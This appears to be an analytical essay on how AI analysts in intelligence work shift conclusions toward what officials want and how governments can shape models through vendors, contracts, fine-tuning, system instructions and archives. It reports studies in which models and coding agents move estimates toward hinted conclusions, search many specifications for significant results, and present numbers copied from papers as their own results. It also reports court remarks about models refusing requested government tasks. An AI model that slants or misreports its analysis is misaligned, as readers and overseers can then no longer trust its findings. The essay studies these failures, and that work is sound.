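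An answer obtained by asking repeatedly until the model gives the desired one is very weak evidence. Suppose the model gives that answer 60 percent of the time when the claim is true and 10 percent of the time when it is false. A single answer, honestly reported, should multiply a reader's odds that the claim is true by six. Someone who asks 20 times and shows only the best result will almost certainly get the desired answer if the claim is true, but he also has an 88 percent chance of getting it if the claim is false. His report should therefore multiply the odds by only about 1.1. A colleague who reads it can't tell whether it shows a single answer or the best of 20.

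Asking again fails if the model always gives the same answer. Huang and Zhang got the same verdict all 21 times on most of their moral questions, although that result is still compatible with the model giving the other verdict up to 13 percent of the time. Asking again works mainly on close questions.

A leader can do something similar with people by trying several agencies. On Tren de Aragua he would have found some support at the FBI, and Kent and his allies concentrated on the part of the memo that described the FBI's dissent. But the number of agencies is limited, and they read many of the same reports. Analysts who refuse also know that somebody asked and can tell colleagues, Congress or reporters, whereas nobody is left to remember nineteen discarded answers from a model. Kent's emails circulated among intelligence officials and reached the newspapers, and a freedom of information request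 led to the memo's release.

### What holds an analyst in place

Giving in would have been better for Collins's career, but he couldn't change the judgment alone. Other agencies had helped settle the February text, and their analysts would have noticed if he had reversed it six weeks later with almost no new evidence. He also had a decades-old reputation among them to protect. By contrast, Curlee's graph in Baghdad was on her own laptop, and a general could delete it without asking another office. Although Collins still lost his job, colleagues and a coordinated text probably protect a judgment better than one person's courage does.

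A model keeps to an answer because of its training, how settled the answer was to begin with, and the text already in the conversation. Written-out reasoning can help. When Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a correct first answer with the full calculation, it abandoned the answer only 4 to 6 points more often under pressure than without it. When they gave it just the result, the difference was 17 to 32 points. But a calculation containing a mistake also helped protect the wrong answer. A user can also remove all of this text by starting a new conversation, whereas Kent could not make Collins forget what the council had written in February.

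The evidence doesn't establish that people are less likely to give in than models. Collins is well known because he held out, and nobody has counted the analysts who didn't. The worst figures for models come from a test designed to make them give in, and no one has tested a sample of CIA analysts over 25 turns of argument.

None of these studies gave human analysts and models the same case and the same objections, and such a comparison would be hard to do well. Kumaran and colleagues could measure a model's confidence without leaving it any memory of having answered, which is impossible with a person. An experimenter also can't threaten to revoke a volunteer's clearance. A modest version seems feasible. Serving analysts and several models could assess the same old case, and a retired official could send them all the same objections, though the analysts would know their jobs weren't at risk.

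## How a hint of the wanted conclusion changes an analysis

An official can show which answer would be welcome without objecting to an answer or even stating an opinion. Asking an AI analyst to "assess whether" a neighboring state ordered a cyberattack leaves the answer open. Asking it to "set out the evidence that" the neighbor did so makes supporting one answer the purpose of the work. If the model uses the same intelligence reports for both requests but gives a higher likelihood that the neighbor was responsible in response to the second, it has shown analytical sycophancy, meaning that a hint of the wanted conclusion changed its result.

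Shifting an analysis toward a hinted conclusion is the closest machine counterpart to anticipatory self-censorship, in which an analyst infers the leader's wishes from the question. Tests that look for open agreement or for capitulation under pushback can miss it. The word "sycophancy" is too broad to single out this behavior. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers apply it to anything from accepting a false claim to praising the user too much. A model could do none of these things and still move a number in the direction somebody wanted.

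Most experiments on this effect use statistical analysis, where an analyst has many defensible choices. Someone who studies whether immigration affects support for welfare must decide how to measure both, which countries to include and which other factors to adjust for. Each set of choices is called a specification, and two reasonable specifications can give opposite answers from the same data. Intelligence analysts have similar freedom when they decide which sources to trust and which explanations to compare.

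### Three ways to ask about a hospital merger

Allen and Peterson invented five years of price records for six departments in 50 hospitals, 18 of which took part in a merger. In these records, the merger gradually raised prices by about 8 percent in cardiology, 10 percent in maternity and 7 percent in emergency rooms, and did not change them in the other three departments. The average rise across all six was 4.17 percent by the end. They then added a general upward trend, seasonal swings, random shocks and missing entries, so that simply comparing prices before and after the merger would mislead.

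A competent analyst would compare the change at the merged hospitals with the change at the others over the same months. This gives a rise of about 2 percent when averaged over the whole period after the merger, including the early months when little had happened. Allen and Peterson consider this a good but not ideal answer.

Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI received the data, along with tools for running code. One request began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger". Another began "I want to show that" they do, and a third "I want to show that" they do not. Most models answered each request 30 times, but Google's, which cost far more to run, answered 15 times. Repeating the test with the same numbers relabeled as shop revenues brought the total to 2,160 responses.

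To measure how far a model gave way to the third request, Allen and Peterson calculated this for each department:

compliance = (μ_N − μ_P) / (μ_N + ε)

Here μ_N is the model's average estimate after the neutral request, μ_P is its average estimate after the request to show no rise, and ε is one millionth, included only to prevent division by zero. A model that averages 2 percent after the neutral request and 0.5 percent after the other has a compliance of 0.75, because its estimate fell by three quarters. A compliance of zero means the wording made no difference. The same formula would work for likelihoods. An AI analyst that puts the likelihood of a threat at 50 percent when asked whether the threat exists, and at 30 percent when asked to show that it doesn't, has a compliance of 0.4.

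The models that were most accurate after the neutral request often shifted most when asked for a particular result. The request to show no rise pulled the estimates of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 strongly toward zero, and the request to show a rise generally pushed the best models' estimates up. Allen and Peterson plot these shifts but don't list them as numbers. Newer models tended to be both more accurate and more compliant, and the pattern was much the same in the shop data.

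The requests also affected which methods the models used. An ideal analysis must allow for the gradual build-up in prices, but very few responses did. Those that did came disproportionately from leading models that had been asked to show a rise, and the better method also makes the rise look bigger. A hint may therefore improve an analysis when the wanted answer is true.

Allen and Peterson suggest that more capable models are better at picking up hints and also see more ways to analyze the data. That is plausible, but their scores may exaggerate the trade-off between accuracy and stability. A model that always reported no effect would have a compliance score of zero, which counts as perfect stability, and its average error would be about 4.2 percentage points, roughly where the best models seem to be on the paper's chart. The formula is also unreliable for the three departments where prices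 didn't rise. An accurate model's neutral estimate there is close to zero, so a trivial change can produce an enormous compliance score. The raw estimates are better evidence, and they do show the leading models shifting their answers toward the hinted conclusion.

### Is "I want to show" a request for advocacy?

Someone who says "I want to show X" may be asking for the best case for X, so a model that supplies it could just be following instructions. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful model could present its findings charitably, or suggest other analyses, without changing its estimates or whether it judges them significant.

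The reply is convincing about the final number, since a lawyer can choose which measurements to stress but shouldn't report a different measurement. It is less convincing about methods, because an advocate does choose the most favorable of several defensible ones. The objection also limits what the experiment can tell us about faint hints, because two of the three requests stated the goal outright.

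For an intelligence agency, though, what the reader believes matters more than whether the model is to blame. A policymaker who sees "likely" in a report usually can't see the request that produced it. If an official asks for the strongest case that a threat exists, an AI analyst can reasonably write one, provided it labels the case as one-sided. Otherwise readers may mistake it for evidence, as happened with the pile of reports on Iraq and al-Qaeda.

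### Asking an agent to search for a result

A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs its own code through a long task, can try dozens of versions of a statistical analysis in an hour. It can therefore easily find one with a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce. Enough tries will usually produce the wanted answer, as will asking a model the same question repeatedly. If each version had a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly showing an effect in the wanted direction, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one of 100 independent versions did so. Real versions overlap, so the chance would be lower.

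In February 2026 Samuel Asher and colleagues at Stanford tested whether two such agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, would search like this. They used four published political science datasets that showed little or no effect and increased the pressure in steps. Balani and Panda (2026) report in *Reporting Under Pressure* that both agents gave stable estimates under ordinary requests and refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. But when a request presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried many specifications and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was larger where the study's design left more choices open.

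The refusals evidently depended on how the request described the search. That offers little protection in government, because officials ask for the range of possibilities, or the worst case the evidence allows, rather than explicitly asking for misconduct. These are legitimate questions, but an official can later present the answers in a speech as the agency's finding.

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) also found that selective reporting depends on the model and the context. In one exercise, Claude explicitly refused to pick the most compelling finding. In another, based on a well-known study of the minimum wage, agents chose a given way of measuring employment or setting up the comparison at least twice and up to 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result. But they still chose one sensible-looking measure 39 percent of the time when another gave a stronger result,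 so significance wasn't their only criterion.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's estimates from the conclusion it draws. The agents analyzed whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each did the analysis 20 times. After a neutral request, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 runs and Codex in 3. When told to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the hypothesis, Claude Code found support in 18 runs and Codex in 5.

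Claude Code's estimates hardly changed. The share that significantly favored the hypothesis rose from 19 to 26 percent, which could be chance. The way Claude Code reached a verdict from the estimates changed much more. After the neutral request, about half of its plans set a rule for the verdict in advance, such as requiring a significant fall in support on at least four of six policies, and 10 of its 20 conclusions cited the rule. When Claude Code was told to select, only 2 conclusions did. Twelve of those plans contained no rule, and at least 10 of the 12 runs concluded that the results supported the hypothesis. In another run, Claude Code made up a rule after seeing the results and decided that 16 of 18 effects in the predicted direction were enough.

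Codex's verdicts barely changed, but the share of its estimates that significantly contradicted the hypothesis fell from 16 to 5 percent. Alizadeh and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the instruction didn't steer Codex's choices. That seems backwards, because steering would produce fewer contrary results, although this difference too could be due to chance.

### Giving the agent a belief

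The same researchers also tried a weaker cue. They told the agents that they were social scientists who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, but did not ask for any particular result. The agents' average estimates did not change. The number of verdicts that the hypothesis was supported rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, increases too small to distinguish from chance. Human teams opposed to immigration produced estimates that leaned slightly toward the hypothesis, but they declared it supported no more often than neutral teams did.

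*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports a very different result on the same question. The team gave some AI agents a belief in favor of immigration and others a belief against it, and told all of them to analyze the data rigorously. The gap between the two sides' average estimates was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare. Opposing beliefs also led to different answers about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and weight.

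The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Miao and colleagues' agents had to run ten rounds of ten specifications, seeing the results as they went, and then choose one of the 100 to report. After the first round, agents given opposite beliefs had nearly identical results. The gap grew as the search went on, and grew again when each agent chose its final report. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates an agent produced, which would hide any bias in the final choice, and they compared a belief with no belief rather than with its opposite. They also used newer models. A belief probably has little effect on a first calculation and more on a long search that ends in a choice, but nobody has tested that explanation directly.

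The agents' notes show how their beliefs skewed the search. One agent with an anti-immigration belief found a slightly negative estimate and treated it as evidence. An agent with the opposite belief found almost the same estimate, suspected that differences between countries were distorting it, and added more controls. Both reactions are defensible, as are many of the tougher questions that managers ask about unwelcome drafts.

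The effect of a hint is hard to spot in the finished reports. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics read summaries of 40 of the analyses, and for 31 of them, most reviewers found no major error. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

### Changing the conclusion or only the tone

Balani and Panda tested whether telling a model how to read results changes its conclusions or only its tone. They gave one unnamed model short summaries of four invented studies. One study found a real effect. In another, a separate factor explained an apparent difference. A third was large enough to show convincingly that there was no effect, and the last was too small to settle anything. Each prompt either gave a neutral instruction or told the model to be completely honest, to look only for weaknesses, or to build the strongest positive case. A second model then judged 30 responses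 to each combination of study and instruction.

| What the study showed | Told to attack: wrong conclusion | Told to attack: slanted tone | Told to find support: wrong conclusion | Told to find support: slanted tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 97% | 100% | 3% | 47% |
| A difference with another explanation | 0% | 83% | 0% | 13% |
| Convincingly no effect | 7% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Too little data to tell | 70% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

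After the neutral instruction, no study led to more than one wrong conclusion in 30. Balani and Panda attribute nearly all the factual errors to two combinations, but those account for only 59 of the 88. Another 21 came from attacking the study that was too small, so the problem is wider than their summary suggests.

The 100 percent figure mostly reflects overconfidence rather than telling the user what he wants to hear. When told to find support in the small study, the model usually said the study had shown there was no effect, which so little data can't establish. Only 5 of the 480 responses made a result look better than it was.

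Getting the model to cast doubt on a sound finding was much easier. When told to look only for weaknesses in the study with a real effect, it questioned the sample size or called the results suspiciously consistent, and ended up doubting the effect. Intelligence agencies respect harsh criticism and sometimes assign people to argue against a draft. But a leader who orders a hostile review of every unwelcome report but no welcome ones could get very one-sided judgments from a model like this.

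Pressure seems to have had the least effect on responses about the study whose result had another explanation. This is partly because the critical reading was correct, so a request to attack the study couldn't produce a wrong conclusion. The request for support is a better test, and it also failed to produce one, changing the tone in only 13 percent of responses. An AI analyst may be harder to sway when it can see a specific reason why a claim fails than when evidence is generally lacking.

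In other cases, the model often kept the right conclusion but slanted the language. When the data convincingly showed no effect, the request for support changed none of the conclusions but slanted the tone of 90 percent of responses. Pillar's example of the two sentences with three exceptions each illustrates how slanted language alone can give a busy policymaker the wrong impression.

### When the file contains the expected answer

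An AI analyst can also learn from the documents it has access to which conclusion people expect. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, asked Claude Code and Codex to recalculate published results from the original data and code, in 221 tasks from 54 papers. Ten tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right answer was to say so. When the agents were not given the published paper, both got all ten right in every run.

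The researchers then supplied the paper and told the agents to select results that "most closely align" with it. Overall accuracy rose from 93 to 94 percent for Claude Code and from 62 to 74 percent for Codex, mainly because Codex stopped giving up when code failed to run. On the impossible tasks, Claude Code was right only 70 percent of the time and Codex 60 percent. In the other cases, the agents took numbers from the paper and presented them as their own results.

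Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the instruction to match the paper, but Claude Code's accuracy on the impossible tasks had already fallen to 63 percent when they supplied the paper without that instruction. Adding the instruction didn't lower it further, so seeing the expected answer was enough to cause the decline. Codex still scored 90 percent with the paper alone, so most of its decline came with the instruction. These differences are rough estimates because there were only ten tasks, each run three times.

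In intelligence work, the files will often contain the answer the government expects. An AI analyst that can search earlier assessments, briefing notes and ministers' speeches will find, for example, the government's preferred figure for an enemy's missile stocks, and may use it as an estimate when the real number is unknown. Hiding the name of the official who is asking wouldn't prevent this.

### The user's nationality

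In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested a much fainter cue on a subject closer to intelligence work. They described invented violations of international law, such as one country's army recruiting children from another, and asked seven models with downloadable weights to classify the conduct, rate its severity or argue for one side. The user was a law student from the attacking country, from the country under attack, or of unstated nationality. A judge model compared the responses without seeing who had asked.

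The user's nationality changed the answers a good deal but seldom in a consistent direction. Qwen3.5-397B, a Chinese model, shifted toward the user's country in 21 percent of comparisons and away from it in 9 percent, a net shift of 12 points. The other six models had net shifts of between 3 and 11 points, none of them statistically significant. MiniMax-M2.7 shifted toward the user's country in 33 percent of comparisons and away from it in 23 percent.

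Two Qwen models were significantly softer on the attacker when answering a student from the attacking country than when answering a student of unstated nationality. MiniMax-M2.7 was harsher on the attacker in the same comparison, though the difference may be due to chance. No model became significantly harsher on the attacker when the student came from the country under attack.

This is mildly reassuring, but nationality is a poor guide to what someone wants. A Russian law student might hope for a defense of Russia or might be collecting evidence against its government. The experiment included no signal nearly as clear as a defense minister asking for the legal case for a strike.

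Abboud and colleagues found a more consistent bias that did not depend on the user. All seven models treated identical conduct less evenly when the countries were real rivals than when they were fictional or on good terms. When responses about Russia and Ukraine favored one side, they favored Ukraine 86 percent of the time, although this lean shrank when the researchers hid the countries' names from the judge. In 22 percent of cases, Qwen3.5-122B disputed the scenario's premise for one country but not the other. Such a bias would affect every official who used the model, whatever they hoped to hear.

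### From statistics to intelligence reports

Newer models don't reliably do better. Among the 14 models Allen and Peterson tested, the newest from late 2025, newer ones tended to do worse. Among later agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 largely kept its verdicts when told to select favorable results, while Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reversed most of its verdicts. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra barely changed their moral verdicts when users in Huang and Zhang's study objected, but that is little evidence of how they would handle a task whose wording favors one answer.

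None of these experiments used intelligence reports, and the effect could be weaker or stronger in intelligence work. An AI analyst summarizing five intercepts has fewer choices to make than one told to try 100 specifications, so it has less opportunity to search for a convenient result. Asher and colleagues found more inflation where a study's design was more flexible. But thin evidence seems to make models easier to mislead. In Balani and Panda's experiment, 56 of the 88 wrong conclusions concerned the study that was too small to settle anything. Errors may also be harder for outsiders to check, because few people outside an agency can see its sources, whereas statisticians can publish their data.

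The most important difference is probably that a statistical analysis produces an estimate before anyone decides what it means. When Claude Code reversed its verdicts on immigration, its estimates did not change, so a careful reader could have compared the two. An intelligence assessment usually has no such estimate to compare with its verdict. The word "likely" is itself the verdict, and it comes from the same kind of judgment that changed in that experiment. ICD 203 assigns "likely" a range of probabilities, but it has no equivalent of the rule about four policies out of six to tell an analyst how much evidence the word requires.

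## How a government can shape its AI analysts

A hint in a request changes one answer, but a government can change all the answers by altering the system that produces them. Its officials can then ask neutral questions. The government can make such changes at six main points.

| Point of control | Who can act | Who would probably notice | How fast a change spreads | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
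| Choice of vendor | The president, a department head, procurement officials | Everyone, including the press | Days for office tools, months for classified systems | Appointing a compliant director |
| Contract terms | Budget and procurement officials | Vendors, and outsiders if the terms are public | With each new or amended contract | Changing the rules for hiring and promotion |
| Fine-tuning | The vendor, or agency engineers who hold the model | Whoever tests the new version | To every copy, once the new version replaces the old | Training a new generation of analysts |
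| System instructions | Whoever administers the software | Few people besides the administrators | Within minutes | A standing order to every analyst |
| Searchable documents | Whoever manages the archive and access to it | Someone who remembers a missing report | At the next search | Keeping reports from analysts |
| Questions | Any policymaker | Whoever reads the requests | One answer at a time, unless the software supplies the wording | Asking again and again about Iraq and al-Qaeda |

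The most visible ways to change an AI analyst tend to be the slowest. Replacing a vendor can involve a public fight that lasts for months. But an administrator can edit a model's system instructions in minutes, and the people who read the model's reports may never see those instructions.

### Choosing the vendor

Huang and Zhang's tests showed that models from different companies differ considerably in how readily they give way. A government could therefore get more agreeable analysis unintentionally, by buying a more agreeable model. Officials who try several products and pick the one they most enjoy using would be repeating OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o. Their choice would also get less public scrutiny than the choice of a CIA director, since a nominee for that job must first answer senators' questions in public.

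The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard a government can press a vendor. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

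On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he would designate it a supply chain risk unless it gave in within three days. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat Claude as essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it. He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 the president ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Classified systems took longer. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers by September.

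Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have disagreed about the designations. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one down. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the law, which was meant for adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

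The government had argued, in part, that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude during a war, or that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors", but it had largely backed away from this by the time of the ruling. Anthropic can't change or shut down a model after delivery. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before anyone uses it. These limits make tampering by the vendor less likely. Anthropic also can't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would have no way of noticing if an agency gave Claude slanted instructions.

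On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. He noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once kept it from doing tasks that government users requested. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, holding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential.

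The judges disagreed mainly about what counts as a supply chain risk. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "deny" to mean only declining to grant something. A vendor could therefore be a risk because of what it did, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the law concerned sabotage and deception. She wrote that it did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She objected that, under the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce a limit that the Pentagon finds unreasonable automatically becomes a risk.

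The Pentagon's position is partly reasonable. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank that supports the administration's position, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander can't plan around software that might refuse partway through an operation. But the Pentagon could solve that problem by buying from another vendor, and the dispute over the designations is about the penalties that went beyond switching vendors.

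On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling remained in effect after the September decision.

Claude's users were free to analyze foreign intelligence throughout, so none of this is evidence that the government tried to change an intelligence judgment. Outside the negotiations over usage, Anthropic had heard only praise from its government customers about Claude's performance.

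Anthropic puts the cost of its dispute with the government at billions of dollars in lost business, Reuters reports. If an agency later asked another vendor to tune its model toward the administration's view of Iran, the vendor's executives would know what had happened to Anthropic when it refused the government. The appeals ruling may or may not help the government punish a refusal, because declining to retrain a model isn't the same as restricting one already sold. But a contract that barred the agency from doing the retraining itself would be a restriction, and under the majority's reading the vendor's good motive for it wouldn't matter.

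Vendors have some leverage too, at least if the government can't easily replace their product with a rival's. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries emailed Anthropic about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The National Security Agency began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April, according to news reports that Lin cites.

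The government has since tightened its control over models already in use. In June, as Constantin describes it, a presidential memo required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. This is a sensible protection against a vendor shutting off a model, but it might also mean that a vendor who found its model had become too agreeable would need the government's permission to fix it.

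### Neutrality as a condition of payment

The administration's main rule on the political content of models works through contracts. In July 2025 the president signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". That December the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, signed by its director, Russell Vought, to tell agencies how to apply the order. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), sets out two principles.

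- Truth-seeking: models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".
- Ideological neutrality: models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the output, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

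Agencies must write both principles into new contracts for language models and, where practical, into existing ones. A vendor must provide at least a usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report answers that break the rules. An agency can ask for more, including the system instructions, the results of bias tests and details of any fine-tuning by a reseller. It can also make compliance a condition of payment and terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

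The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a standard clause that shows how enforcement might work. If the government "reasonably determines" that a vendor has materially failed to comply, it sends a notice with a deadline, and the vendor must fix the problem at its own expense. If the vendor doesn't, the department can withhold payment, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluations or pursue termination. The vendor must also test for ideological bias using questions that the government defines or approves.

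These rules can be read as a demand for honest models, and anyone worried about AI analysts telling leaders what they want to hear should like most of them. The first principle is close to the standard ICD 203 sets for human analysts, and a model that raised a likelihood estimate to please a minister would violate it. Access to a vendor's system instructions is also what an agency needs to find a hidden slant.

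The rules can also be read as letting the buyer decide what counts as bias. The order's title mentions only "woke" AI, and the memorandum doesn't define an ideological dogma. Officials who dismissed human analysts over their answer about Tren de Aragua, saying they were ending politicization, could call the same answer from an AI analyst biased and tell the vendor to correct it. A vendor that adjusted its model after each such notice would be like Prendergast's employee, who is rewarded for agreeing with the manager.

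The wording limits this somewhat. The Energy Department's clause refers to "systematic" bias and material failures, so a single unwelcome answer shouldn't be enough, and a vendor could contest an unreasonable finding in court. The memorandum also suggests tests with paired questions. A test might ask about the same conduct by each party and compare the answers. Such tests are fairly hard to rig if outsiders can see the questions. The principles as a whole support the first reading, but the government's control over enforcement makes the second a real risk.

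The ban on encoding partisan judgments applies to developers. The memorandum lists customizable system instructions among the controls an agency may want to ask about, but it sets no similar limit on what the agency writes in them.

M-26-04 doesn't bind national security systems, a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence activities, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The rule therefore doesn't fully protect or fully pressure an AI analyst working on classified reports. It could still affect that analyst indirectly, because a vendor that adjusts its model to satisfy civilian agencies may sell much the same model to the CIA.

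### Fine-tuning

An intelligence agency has good reasons to want a specially trained model, because it needs one that will discuss nerve agents and that understands how intelligence reports describe their sources. Anthropic makes a version called Claude Gov for national security users. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests.

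The same technique can change a model's politics. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, and most scored left of center. He then fine-tuned one model on material that included articles from left-leaning magazines, and another on material from right-leaning ones. Their scores moved in the directions he intended, with only a modest amount of text and computing power.

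An agency could slant an AI analyst this way without trying to. It might fine-tune the model on its own finished reports, which seems an obvious way to teach the house style. In the earlier example of managers who are harder on unwelcome drafts, the model would learn from a set of reports that was 64 percent welcome, although analysts had written equal numbers of welcome and unwelcome drafts. If the agency excluded reports it had withdrawn, such as the 19 that the CIA retracted or revised, the leadership's decisions about what to withdraw would also shape what the model learned.

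People who test a new version have the best chance of noticing such a slant. Before approving a model, the Pentagon compares its answers with those of earlier models and of people. This check is useful, but the testers work for the buyer and may be looking for refusals, factual mistakes and security holes rather than a lean toward current policy. An agency takes many years to replace a generation of analysts, and the older ones can tell newcomers how things used to work. Retraining a model is much faster, and the old version can't be consulted unless somebody keeps a copy.

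### System instructions

Some of the clearest public examples of system instructions changing political answers involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, Grok started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then published the instructions so outsiders could check them.

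A second case that July looks more like a leader correcting an analyst. Asked about the biggest threat to Western civilization, Grok named polarization driven by misinformation. Musk publicly apologized for the answer, which he called idiotic, and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok named low birth rates. The New York Times put 41 political questions to different versions of Grok and found that by July 11 the changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right, but about a third to the left. So an instruction can change one answer overnight, but its effects on other answers are harder to control.

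These cases and Rozado's experiment concern opinions on contested political questions, not intelligence analysis, so they don't show how far a similar instruction would move an estimate of a country's missile stocks. But Claude Fable 5.1 more readily asserts fairly harmless falsehoods when instructed to, which is some reason for concern.

An administrator can bias a model without telling it to say anything false. Suppose the instruction is, "Do not judge a threat unlikely without two independent sources." If the model can judge the same threat likely from one source, the instruction will push every close call toward alarm, though a manager could defend it to any inquiry as good practice. It would reverse the burden of proof, as analysts did when they assessed Iraq's weapons.

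Members of the public caught the first change to Grok because it produced bizarre answers in front of a large audience. A subtle instruction in a classified system might affect only a few hundred users, each of whom sees only her own answers. A similar order to human analysts would be hard to keep secret, because thousands of them would have to read it and one might send it to a newspaper, as happened with much milder requests over Tren de Aragua.

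### The archive and the request

A government can also change what the model reads without changing the model itself. Suppose an archive holds eleven reports on whether a neighboring state ordered an attack. Five suggest that it did, each doubling the odds, and six suggest that it did not, each halving them. An AI analyst that starts at even odds and weighs the reports correctly ends at 1 to 2, or 33 percent, which is "unlikely" under ICD 203. If someone removes two of the six contrary reports from the search index, the same reasoning gives 2 to 1, or 67 percent, which is "likely".

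The model in this example cites only real sources and does nothing wrong, so no test of its honesty would find a problem. Only someone who remembered the missing reports or had access to a different archive would notice the omission. Agencies have always kept some reports from some analysts, usually to protect sources. An archive manager could give the same reason for hiding these two, and it might be true.

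It is harder to hide information from human analysts, who remember what they read last year and talk to colleagues in other agencies. An AI analyst that starts each session without memory knows only what it learned in training and what it can find that day, so withdrawing a report from the archive could come close to erasing it.

The last point of control is the wording of the question, which any policymaker can choose. The hospital and immigration experiments show how much it can matter. A slanted question normally affects only one answer, but an agency could spread the slant by building standard requests into its software as buttons for common tasks. If the software had a button for "identify indicators of hostile intent" but none for finding signs of peaceful intent, every desk using it would send the same one-sided request.

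Analysts' limited time used to put some restraint on repeated requests. When the Bush administration kept asking about Iraq and al-Qaeda, each search took analysts away from other work, which gave their managers an acceptable reason to complain. An AI analyst can run the same search every morning with almost no time taken from other work, so the reports will pile up faster.

### China, and data that a leader has already shaped

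Chinese law regulates the political content of models much more directly. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They also prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power. The measures don't apply to organizations that use such systems without offering them to the public, which presumably exempts military intelligence. The American memorandum has a similar gap, and Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

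But a military exemption doesn't change the model that the military starts from. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity reported that when it asked DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, how Taiwanese independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, R1 recited Beijing's position on Taiwan instead of answering. A political rule had prevented the model from giving a forecast. Perplexity then fine-tuned R1 to answer such questions. A Chinese intelligence unit would be technically able to do the same, but an officer might hesitate to propose removing the party line from a model.

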